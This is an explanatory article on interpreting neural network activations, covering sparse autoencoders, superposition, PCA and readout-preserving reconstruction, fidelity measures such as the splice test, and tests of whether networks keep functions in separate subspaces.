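# Interpretable descriptions and faithful reconstruction of neural network activations

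## What does it mean to describe or reconstruct a network's internal state?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The list of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one token is an *activation*. It typically has thousands of entries, none of them labeled. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, want descriptions of activations that a person can read and use. They also want a description to contain enough information to rebuild the activation, or at least to let the network continue working as before.

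Much of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running total for each token. The total starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token, and every layer then adds to it twice. An attention module adds information gathered from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a computation on that position alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

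$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the two terms in the sum are the additions made by layer $k$ (the formula leaves out some rescaling steps). This total is the *residual stream*. Every later layer takes it as input, and by then it is a sum of many contributions with nothing to mark where one ends and the next begins.

The units inside an MLP are called *neurons*. In the simplest design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

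### One point, several coordinate systems

Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, and for some token they are (3, 1). The activation is a point in a plane, three steps along the first axis and one along the second. A *direction* is an arrow of length one starting at the origin. Projecting the activation onto a direction gives a single number that measures how far the point lies along it, which is 3 for the direction (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). A *subspace* is the set of all points you can reach by adding multiples of one or more directions. With one direction, it is a line through the origin. In a real network with thousands of dimensions, a subspace might have one dimension or several hundred.

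The two axes form a *basis* for the plane, which means that there are as many independent directions as dimensions and every point has exactly one pair of coordinates. The plane has many other bases, such as the one made by rotating both axes by 45 degrees, to $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. In this basis, the same activation has the coordinates 2.83 and −1.41. Multiplying each coordinate by its direction and adding the results gives (3, 1) again.

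A *dictionary* has more directions than dimensions. Suppose we add $d = (3,1)/\sqrt{10}$, which points in the direction of the activation, to the two original axes. We can then write the activation as 3 and 1 along the axes, as 3.16 along $d$ alone, or as any of infinitely many mixtures. We need another rule to choose one, usually sparsity. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the task is to find a dictionary $D$ and a code $z$ such that $h \approx Dz$ and only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to do this from a large collection of activations. Each entry of its code is a *latent*, and each latent has one dictionary direction.

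A layer of ReLU neurons has a privileged basis, meaning that the network's own operations make its axes special. The ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately, so rotating the axes would change what the layer computes. No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way, so in theory its individual coordinates should mean nothing in particular. In trained transformers, however, individual coordinates do stand out to some extent. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why and tentatively attributed it to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time.

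### Features and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. Barez and colleagues allow a feature to be a concept that the network uses consistently but that people have no word for. They also require that a feature both predict the concept and affect the network's behaviour when someone changes it. What a method finds in an activation is therefore a candidate feature until someone has shown that it meets both conditions.

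The simplest working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis: each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. However, some features are known to need several dimensions or to combine nonlinearly.

If every neuron stood for one feature, the list of neuron values would be a readable description, but often a neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron that fired for images of clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*, and rotation is one harmless way they can arise. In a plane with one neuron per axis, if "French" lies along the first axis and "dog" along the second,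 each neuron tracks one feature. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, so the features have to be read along their own directions instead of the neuron axes. Those directions are still at right angles, and rotating back restores the original code, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

The *superposition hypothesis* makes the stronger claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which forces some of their directions to overlap. Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three features in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first is present, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the correct strengths. If two are present at strength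 1, each projection onto their directions is ½, which understates their strength but still identifies the right pair. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features. The arrangement therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

If superposition were common, no basis could give each feature its own coordinate, and researchers would need a dictionary. This argument is largely why they build SAEs. But Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", and some researchers now doubt that it was ever the right account of polysemantic neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejects it for InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied much of the early evidence. In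 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### Measuring compactness

The most common measure of an SAE's compactness is *L0*, the average number of latents that are non-zero for one activation. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the Qwen3 family of language models, aiming for L0 values of 80 and 160. A low L0 alone doesn't make a description useful. A dictionary with a separate direction for every recorded activation would reach an L0 of 1, just as $d$ does for (3, 1), but a reader would learn nothing from it. The size of the dictionary therefore matters too. He and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and about 65,000 directions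 for their smallest model.

A short code can still have parts that nobody can interpret. To check for this, researchers compute an *explanation score*. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they share. A model given only that description then predicts where the latent will be active in other text, and the score measures how good those predictions are. A high score means that the description fits the latent, but it does not establish that the network uses what is described, as Shi and colleagues note in their comparison of metrics. Anyone who wants to act on a latent has to test its effect directly, by adding its direction to the activation or removing it and observing how the output changes.

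### Measuring fidelity

Write $\hat h$ for the reconstruction of an activation $h$, and $\bar h$ for the average activation. *Variance explained* is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

with both averages taken over many activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The formula weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. What the later layers do with that direction does not enter into it.

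In the *splice test*, one runs the network on some text, replaces the activation at a chosen layer with its reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run unchanged, and compares the resulting predictions with the original ones. The comparison can use the change in loss, which is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. It can also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the original network gives to token $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability after the swap. KL divergence is stricter because it registers changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the one that actually came next.

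Papers often rescale the loss into a percentage "recovered", which depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. If replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 9.0, the reconstruction has recovered 95% of the difference. If the baseline is instead the average activation, which raises the loss to 6.0, the same reconstruction has recovered 90%. Shi and colleagues report that both baselines are in use, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

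Variance explained and the splice test can also lead to different conclusions about whether extra latents are useful. When He and colleagues averaged their results over all layers, a larger L0 made little difference to variance explained but generally improved the splice test results. The extra latents did little to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction, but the network's predictions still benefited from them.

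A third measure of fidelity is how well particular variables can be recovered from the reconstructions. A *readout*, or linear probe, is a linear predictor that recovers a variable from activations, such as whether the text is in French. If a readout works on the original activations, one can test whether it also works on the reconstructions. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variable's variance that the predictor explains. One can also fit a new readout to the reconstructions. This test is more lenient because it fails only if no linear predictor can recover the variable, whereas the original readout also fails if the information has moved to a different direction.

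But a failed readout does not prove that the information is gone. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single number stores two features as the first minus the second. Each feature is independently present with probability $p$. No linear readout can score above ½ for either feature, however rare they are. A readout with a ReLU scores $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.95 when each feature is present 5% of the time. It errs only when both features are present and cancel out.

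None of these tests shows that a description captures how the network computes its answer. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) calls an explanation "faithful" only if it does, and asks for interventions to prove it. Reconstruction fidelity is a weaker property, because a substitute can preserve every prediction and still differ from the original in its internal organisation.

### When a change of coordinates loses something

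If the columns of a matrix $B$ are the directions of a basis, an activation $h$ has coordinates $c = B^{-1}h$ in that basis, and $h = Bc$ recovers it exactly. The network could even run on these coordinates, because the next layer could compute $(WB)c$ instead of $Wh$ and get the same result. Variance explained is 1, the splice test shows no change, and every readout still works after the same conversion. This is true of every basis, whether or not its directions have plain English names.

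Readable labels therefore don't by themselves limit which activations can be reconstructed. For example, each J-lens vector is a direction tied to one token in the model's vocabulary by its average effect on the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later. Shi and colleagues observe that these vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream and can span all of it, so unrestricted combinations of them could rebuild any activation. A description in J-lens vectors leaves something out only because its users combine only a few of them.

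Suppose the description in the two-dimensional example can use only one coordinate. For (3, 1), the best choice on the original axes is 3 along the first, which keeps 90% of the activation's squared length. The best choice on the rotated axes is 2.83 along $u$, which keeps 80%. For (1, −2), the rotated axes do better, keeping 90% compared with 80% for the original axes. Adding $d$ to the dictionary makes the description of (3, 1) perfect, but $d$ on its own keeps only 2% for (1, −2). The better basis therefore depends on which activations the network produces, whereas the two bases were equally good for every activation when both coordinates were allowed. Zhao makes the same observation about SAEs: a dense code that reconstructs well may do equally well after a rotation, and the sparsity requirement is what favours some coordinates over others.

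A complete list of coordinates describes a residual stream exactly, but with thousands of dimensions it is too long for anyone to read. A usable description is limited to a few dozen directions or a paragraph of text, so someone has to choose what to include. The directions along which activations vary most are best for minimizing squared reconstruction error, while directions with a clear meaning and a known effect on the output are more useful for understanding the network or changing what it does. This raises the question of whether one short description can include both.

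## Why can an accurate reconstruction lose what a reader wants to know?

The variables a reader wants to know, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, may lie along directions in which activations hardly vary. A short description that minimizes squared error omits those directions first.

### Principal component analysis

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) is the standard method for finding the directions along which activations vary most. It subtracts the average from $n$ activations and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $X$. The first direction is the one along which the rows vary most, and each later direction is the one along which they vary most at right angles to all earlier directions. The squared singular value $\sigma_i^2$ of $X$ is the sum of the rows' squared projections onto direction $i$, so it measures how much of the total variation lies along that direction.

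Keeping the top $r$ directions gives the smallest squared error of any reconstruction confined to $r$ dimensions. For a single direction, this follows from Pythagoras' theorem. An activation's squared length is the squared length of its component along the chosen direction plus that of its component at right angles to it. The second term is the squared error. The total doesn't depend on the direction, so maximizing the first term minimizes the error. Eckart and Young proved the general result in 1936. The remaining squared error is the sum of the omitted $\sigma_i^2$.

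Suppose a set of activations varies along only two directions, with squared singular values of 99 and 1. The large direction tracks a token's position in the text, and the small one tracks whether the sentence contains a negation. The best one-dimensional reconstruction keeps position and explains 99% of the variance, but it gives every token the same negation coordinate. PCA's coordinates are uncorrelated, so position doesn't help to predict negation linearly, and a linear readout of negation fitted to the reconstructions has an $R^2$ of 0. A linear readout fitted to the original activations predicts negation perfectly. It only needs a weight about ten times as large as a readout of position would, and a later layer of the network could apply such a weight too.

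Statisticians met this problem long before PCA was applied to language models. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) objected to textbook advice to discard low-variance components before fitting a regression. One of his examples was predicting the height of the cloud base from the surface temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the surface air would be saturated with water vapour. The two rise and fall together, so their sum has a high variance and their difference a low one. But cloud height depends on humidity, which the difference measures. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, the component that was roughly this difference accounted for only 0.4% of the variation but was easily the best predictor.

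Language models can be even more lopsided than the 99-to-1 example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction carries between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They trace it to *massive activations*, unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, which draw the attention modules toward those tokens. If this direction has a share $w$ of the variance and an SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

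$$\text{total unexplained share} \approx (1-w) \times \text{unexplained share of everything else}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the top direction unexplained. Someone who saw only the total would underestimate the error in the rest of the activation by a factor of about 890. To reduce this error, they remove the top direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. This cut the error on the rest by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

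### Variance and what the network computes

Losing a direction with little variance can matter, because the network may still depend on it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs in two independent ways, one depending on an easy linear feature and the other on a hard nonlinear feature. It generalized perfectly on both. A simple linear classifier could read both answers from the last hidden layer, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance there and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. The order of learning was part of the cause, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

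Discarding a small share of the variance in a language model's activations can make its predictions much worse. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small onto their top principal components at blocks 3 to 8 and measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss. The model's normal perplexity in this test was 47, which means it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose to 3,441 with 8 dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance, and was still 145 with 256 dimensions, which held about 99.9%. Errors at successive blocks may have compounded, so a single projection might do less damage. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2 probably account for much of the variance that the first few components captured.

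A change that barely moves a language model's output scores can also have a large effect on its predictions. The model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix called the *unembedding*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) ranked the directions of the final activation by how strongly this matrix amplifies them. Changes along the bottom 5% moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, yet in all ten models tested they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. Xu attributes this to most of the vocabulary being implausible at any given point. After "She poured the milk into the", the prediction depends mainly on the difference between the scores for "cup" and "glass", and the bottom directions carry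 a large share of such differences. Removing the least amplified directions from the unembedding also raised the loss more than removing random ones, although in almost every model it moved the logits less.

Xu ranked directions by the model's weights rather than by the variance of its activations. He found that how much the logits changed was a reasonable guide to the effect on predictions over most of the ranking, with the failures concentrated at the very bottom. Researchers have reported large effects from another low-variance part of the activation, the J-space, which consists of sparse non-negative combinations of J-lens vectors.

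### Measuring which readouts survive

If variance explained is a poor guide, one could instead ask directly which variables a reader can still recover. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, turns this question into a measure of error. Let $y$ be a list of $n$ values, one per activation, for instance 1 where the sentence contains a negation and 0 elsewhere. A *ridge* readout is a linear predictor with weights $w$ chosen to minimize

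$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. Its predictions are $K_X y$, with

$$K_X = X(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top .$$

The matrix $K_X$ does not depend on $y$, so multiplying it by any variable gives the best ridge predictions of that variable from these activations. Deshpande computes the corresponding matrix $K_{\hat X}$ for the reconstructions $\hat X$ and defines the distortion of $y$ as $\lVert K_Xy-K_{\hat X}y\rVert^2$. This is the squared difference between the predictions of two readouts, one fitted to the original activations and the other fitted separately to the reconstructions.

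He then proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equal sparsity but distort different variables. His example needs only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with $n\lambda = 1$. Variable A is 1 for the activation (1, 0) and 0 for the other, and variable B is the reverse. Because of the penalty on weights, the readout from the original activations predicts ½ where the true value is 1. Now let one reconstruction stretch (1, 0) to (1.5, 0) and another stretch (0, 1) to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one non-zero coordinate per activation. Stretching (1, 0) changes the prediction for A from 0.5 to 0.69, a distortion of 0.037, and leaves B untouched. Stretching (0, 1) does the opposite. (The prediction of 0.69 happens to be closer to the truth. Distortion counts any departure from the original readout, including an improvement.)

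Deshpande also shows a limit to this freedom. For activations of bounded size and a fixed penalty, distortion must go to zero as the squared error does. The choice of what to preserve still matters when the error is substantial, as it is with a sparse code.

What would the best reconstruction be if the aim were to preserve readouts and the only restriction were a limit of $r$ dimensions? Each principal direction now has a readout strength

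$$q_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+n\lambda},$$

and omitting it costs $q_i^2$ instead of $\sigma_i^2$. The proof applies Eckart and Young's theorem again, this time to $K_X$. A reconstruction with $r$ dimensions gives a $K_{\hat X}$ of rank at most $r$, so the smallest possible total distortion is the sum of the omitted $q_i^2$, and ordinary PCA achieves it.

For the position and negation directions, the costs depend heavily on the penalty:

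| | Squared error | Readouts, $n\lambda=0.01$ | Readouts, $n\lambda=1$ | Readouts, $n\lambda=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of omitting position | 99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.0081 |
| Cost of omitting negation | 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| Ratio | 99 | 1.02 | 3.92 | about 8,100 |

With $n\lambda=1$, omitting position loses only about four times as much as omitting negation, because extra variance does little to improve a readout's recovery of a direction it already recovers well. With a very heavy penalty, the measure favours large directions even more than squared error does, because the penalty discourages the large weights that readouts need to recover small directions. But omitting position loses more than omitting negation in every column. As long as all variables count equally, the measure ranks directions in the same order as PCA, and a reader who wanted negation would still lose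 it.

To change the ranking, someone has to specify which variables matter. Deshpande gives each direction a weight $\omega_i$ for how much the variables of interest depend on it, and the best reconstruction keeps the directions with the largest $\omega_i q_i^2$. In the example with $n\lambda=1$, negation displaces position once its weight is more than about 3.9 times position's, compared with more than 99 times under squared error multiplied by the same weights. The $\omega_i q_i^2$ rule is exact only if the weighting and the activations share the same axes. Otherwise, the best reconstruction may mix several of the original directions.

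### Training an SAE to preserve readouts

The theorem doesn't settle what an SAE will preserve, because an SAE can use different directions for different activations rather than just limiting the number of dimensions. Deshpande trained what he calls decoder-preserving SAEs, whose loss adds readout distortion, estimated on randomly drawn target variables, to the usual squared error.

The first test used synthetic data built from known sparse features. Some low-amplitude features formed a protected subspace, and the training loss gave extra weight to variables in it. On new combinations of those features, median distortion was 25.3% lower than for an SAE trained on squared error alone, and distortion was lower in all ten repetitions. Reconstruction error did not rise. Varying the extra weight sixteenfold barely changed the result, and the sudden switch that the selection rule predicts for two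 directions never appeared. The rule explains why extra weight can help, but it doesn't predict how much a real SAE needs.

On GPT-2 small, he trained three pairs of SAEs on the residual stream after block 8, each with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. Both SAEs in a pair started with the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order. The decoder-preserving version reduced readout distortion by 10.6 to 11.4% on held-out text, with very slightly lower reconstruction error. Among random target variables, 67 to 69% were clearly better preserved and 9 to 10% clearly worse. Putting more emphasis on readouts reduced distortion by about 24% but increased reconstruction error by about 7%.

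These language-model runs weighted all target variables equally, so they show only that an SAE can preserve more readouts on average without increasing squared error. Deshpande has demonstrated that an SAE can protect a specific, chosen variable only on synthetic data, not with a real variable such as negation.

The gain also did not make individual latents more informative. In one pair of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, another small language model, Deshpande fitted probes that could each use only five latents to detect labelled concepts. Averaged over 60 families of concepts, probes on the decoder-preserving SAE scored 0.004 lower than probes on the other SAE, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A reconstruction can preserve information without concentrating it in a few latents that a person could inspect.

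*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) reports nearly the opposite effect from a different change to training, which rescales activations to give every principal direction the same variance before encoding. Variance explained fell by about 5%, while the accuracy of probes that used a single latent rose by about 7%, from 0.76 to 0.81. When Deshpande tried a loss based on the same equalizing idea, readout distortion got about 12% worse. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but together the results suggest that preserving information and concentrating it in a few latents are separate goals. Equal variance also gives directions that contain only noise as much influence on the code as any other, which Sarawatula and Klindt suggest as a reason for the loss in fidelity.

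### Choosing directions for a single purpose

The opposite extreme from reconstruction is to keep only what one task needs, regardless of how much of the activations' variance that explains. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) does this for a task outside the model, predicting the brain activity of people listening to a story or watching a film. Neuroscientists have known for some years that language-model activations predict such brain activity well. Paris and Finn asked how much of the activation the prediction requires.

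They gave the models a transcript of what each person heard and fitted a ridge readout from the activations to the brain recordings. Then they found the main patterns in the readout's predictions and traced each back to a direction in activation space. They kept only the top $k$ directions, fitted a new readout, and tested it on held-out data. They repeated this for many values of $k$ and did the same with the top $k$ principal components. They ran the comparison on three datasets, two recorded with electrodes inside the skull and one with brain scans, using five trained language models and one untrained one.

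Between 1 and 3% of the dimensions were enough to match the prediction from the full activations. In the dataset recorded during a podcast, the average was 20. PCA generally needed hundreds. Directions chosen from one group of participants also worked for a participant outside that group, so they aren't specific to one person's brain. They transferred less well between datasets, partly because the stories and films differed.

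By Eckart and Young's theorem, no set of 20 directions can reconstruct the activations better than the top 20 principal components. Yet 20 other directions performed as well on this task as hundreds of principal components. That so few were enough may be due more to the brain recordings than to the models. Paris and Finn point out that coarse recordings may contain only a few dimensions of usable signal, in which case richer data would require more of the activation.

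Their result also shows that a readout is weak evidence of what the model represents. The directions they found predicted the loudness of the speech better than an equal number of principal components did, even though the models had received only a written transcript. The directions presumably track features of the text that tend to accompany louder speech.

### Refitted readouts and the frozen network

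Deshpande's measure fits all its readouts anew to the reconstructions, but the weights in the rest of the network are frozen and depend on each piece of information being where it was during training.

A reconstruction could swap the two coordinates of every activation, putting negation where position was and position where negation was. A refitted readout would swap its weights and predict as well as before, but the next layer would treat every negation as a position. More generally, Deshpande proves that distortion is zero for every variable exactly when $XX^\top = \hat X\hat X^\top$. For activations of equal dimension, this means that the reconstruction is a rotation or reflection of the original. His loss therefore keeps the squared-error term, which ties the reconstruction to the original coordinates.

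About halfway through Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model, the activations already contain much of the information about the model's final prediction, but not in a form that its own output head can use. When Salfati applied that head (the unembedding and the rescaling before it) to these activations, its top prediction matched the full model's for only 5.5% of tokens. A head trained for that layer matched on 30.2%.

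A reconstruction that improves the average over all readouts and all text can still harm the particular computation that someone wants to study. Deshpande ran the splice test on his GPT-2 reconstructions to see whether the better readouts carried over to the model's predictions. On ordinary web text, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 1 to 3% lower with the decoder-preserving reconstructions than with the standard SAEs. But the decoder-preserving reconstructions did worse on indirect-object identification, where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" (the right answer is "Mary"). The unaltered model was right on 99.7% of these prompts. Accuracy with the decoder-preserving reconstructions was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the standard ones in all three pairs.

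A readout may also find information that the network does not use, even in the original activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged statements true or false. They ranked SAE latents by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for about 10% of statements on average, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones.

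*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage in training when a small model does worse than chance at choosing between two names. It identifies a direction that indicates whether a name has appeared before. Subtracting this direction lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.297 at half strength, and to 0.230 at four times full strength. Accuracy should have risen if the direction was causing the errors, as had seemed plausible.

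## Do networks keep different functions in separate subspaces?

To test what a network uses part of an activation for, a researcher can remove that part and see which abilities get worse. One such experiment is weak evidence of specialization. Suppose removing a subspace makes a language model worse at grammar but doesn't affect its recall of facts. The subspace might be specialized for grammar, or grammar might be the more fragile ability, in which case removing many other subspaces would have had the same effect.

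Neuropsychologists' standard evidence that two functions are separate is a *double dissociation*, a pair of brain injuries in which one impairs function A and spares function B, and the other does the reverse. One function being more fragile than the other can't explain both results. The same test in a network needs two subspaces, and removing either one must impair its own function and spare the other. The degree to which a removal does this is its *selectivity*. Any claim that part of an activation serves some functions and not others, including claims about the J-space, needs this kind of evidence.

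### Mixed selectivity

Researchers have mostly looked for specialization in single neurons, and they often find *mixed selectivity*, meaning that neurons respond to combinations of task variables instead of just one. A network can still keep different functions separate even if its neurons are thoroughly mixed, and some researchers argue that neurons are more readable than these findings suggest.

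A rotation can produce mixed neurons, as with the features for "French" and "dog". Suppose a layer has two neurons. Function A depends on the activation's coordinate $a$ along $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and function B depends on its coordinate $b$ along $v = (-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Setting the first neuron to zero changes both coordinates to $(a+b)/2$, which harms both functions. Removing the component along $u$ instead sets $a$ to zero and leaves $b$ unchanged.

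A rotation cannot always separate two functions. Let the activation be $af + bg$, where $f = (1,0)$ and $g = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ are 60 degrees apart. If we use $f$ and the direction perpendicular to it as axes, removing the second coordinate leaves $(a + b/2,\, 0)$, so what A depends on still includes $b$. No other pair of perpendicular axes separates $a$ and $b$ cleanly either. A linear map that sends $f$ to one axis and $g$ to the other does, so we can remove either component by setting its coordinate to zero and then undoing the map.

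Such a map exists for any two directions that aren't parallel, but it has to stretch some directions more than others. Its *condition number*, the largest stretch divided by the smallest, is 1 for a rotation, about 1.7 for directions 60 degrees apart, and about 23 for directions 5 degrees apart. Without a limit on this number, a method that allows any linear map could count two almost identical directions as separate.

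### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn these cases into a general test. They multiply an activation $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks of coordinates:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

The first two blocks are for the functions under study. The third, the *residual subspace* (unrelated to the residual stream), holds everything else. To remove function A, they set $z_A$ to zero and multiply by $Q^{-1}$.

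$Q$ can come from three families of transformations. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it separates the two functions if they use different neurons. An orthogonal transformation can also rotate the axes, and an invertible map with a bounded condition number can also stretch and shear them. Each family contains the one before it, so the most restrictive family that works shows how the network has arranged the functions.

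They measure success with a *double dissociation index*:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\left(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\right).$$

Here $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the accuracy a function loses when its own subspace is removed, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the accuracy it loses when the other function's subspace is removed. In one experiment, small networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a cue for which to report. Their accuracy was 87% on each. Removing the motion subspace lowered it to 51% for motion and 84% for colour, and removing the colour subspace lowered it to 56% for colour and 85% for motion. The smaller of the two intended losses was 31 percentage points and the larger of the two unintended losses was 4, which gives an index of about 0.28. Guessing would be right half the time, so a removal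 that reduced the network to guessing would give an index of at most about 0.37.

Saha and colleagues study recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own state back in. They train $Q$ together with two linear readouts, which must perform task A from $z_A$ alone and task B from $z_B$ alone. They minimize $E_A + E_B + \lambda P(Q)$, where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the readouts' errors and the penalty $P$ keeps $Q$ within its family. This rewards each subspace for containing enough information to perform its task, not for causing selective damage when removed. They do use an approximate damage score to choose which stage of training to keep, but they compute the final index on new trials.

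Saha and colleagues' main test revisits a puzzle from 2019, when Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks at once. Clusters of specialized neurons developed in networks with softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU, but not in networks with tanh units, which squash their input to between −1 and 1. Saha's team trained both kinds of network, with 256 units each, on 11 tasks. They then tried to separate two tasks that share no computation, reporting the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They compared how much each unit's activity varied in one task with how much it varied in the other. By this measure, 74% of softplus units specialized in one of the two tasks, against 30% of tanh units.

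| Transformation | DDI, softplus network | DDI, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| None (units ranked by specialization) | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned permutation | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network therefore does keep the two tasks partly separate, just not in separate neurons. An answer counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the target, so random answers would be right about 20% of the time and a network reduced to guessing could not score much above 0.75. The softplus scores are close to that limit and the tanh scores are well short of it. (The invertible map scores slightly below the rotation for softplus even though it includes every rotation, presumably because the training doesn't always find the best solution.)

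The result covers one of 55 possible pairs of tasks. Saha and colleagues tried two more pairs, in which one task reuses the other's computation, and the best score from any setting of the linear map was 0.05. Such low scores are expected if the method detects real separation, but they also mean that most of what these networks do may not separate as cleanly. In the motion-and-colour networks, only the more flexible map produced a meaningful score; neurons and rotations did not.

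To test whether a sufficiently flexible map could produce a dissociation in any network, they generated 100 random maps for each learned map in the motion-and-colour networks. The random maps had exactly the same amounts of stretching but in random orientations. Their average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers reached 0.01. Flexibility alone therefore does not explain the dissociation.

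### Content, style, syntax and meaning

Pretrained vision and language models don't have two tasks with separate answers, so Saha and colleagues train $Q$ on pairs of examples instead. In Swin-Base, an image classifier, they looked for separate subspaces for an image's content (its objects and layout) and its style (texture, colours and rendering). They combined 800 photographs with the styles of 800 paintings to make 640,000 training images. If $x_i^+$ has the same content as image $x_i$ but a different style, the loss for the content subspace is

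$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\frac1N \sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_A(x_i), z_A(x_i^+))/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_A(x_i), z_A(x_j))/\tau)},$$

where sim measures similarity and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest matches. It pulls images with the same content together in the content coordinates and pushes others apart. A matching loss does the same for style.

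The test set had 10,000 new images, each with 99 others of the same content and 99 of the same style. The test compared each image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace with its 99 nearest neighbours in the content subspace. With the invertible map, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace, and the corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. A rotation gave 7.2 for style and 2.6 for content, and a permutation gave 1.1 and 1.0, or almost no separation. With random labels, the ratios stayed near 1 for all three kinds of map. Most other vision models followed the same pattern, but in the ResNet family even the invertible map separated content from style only slightly.

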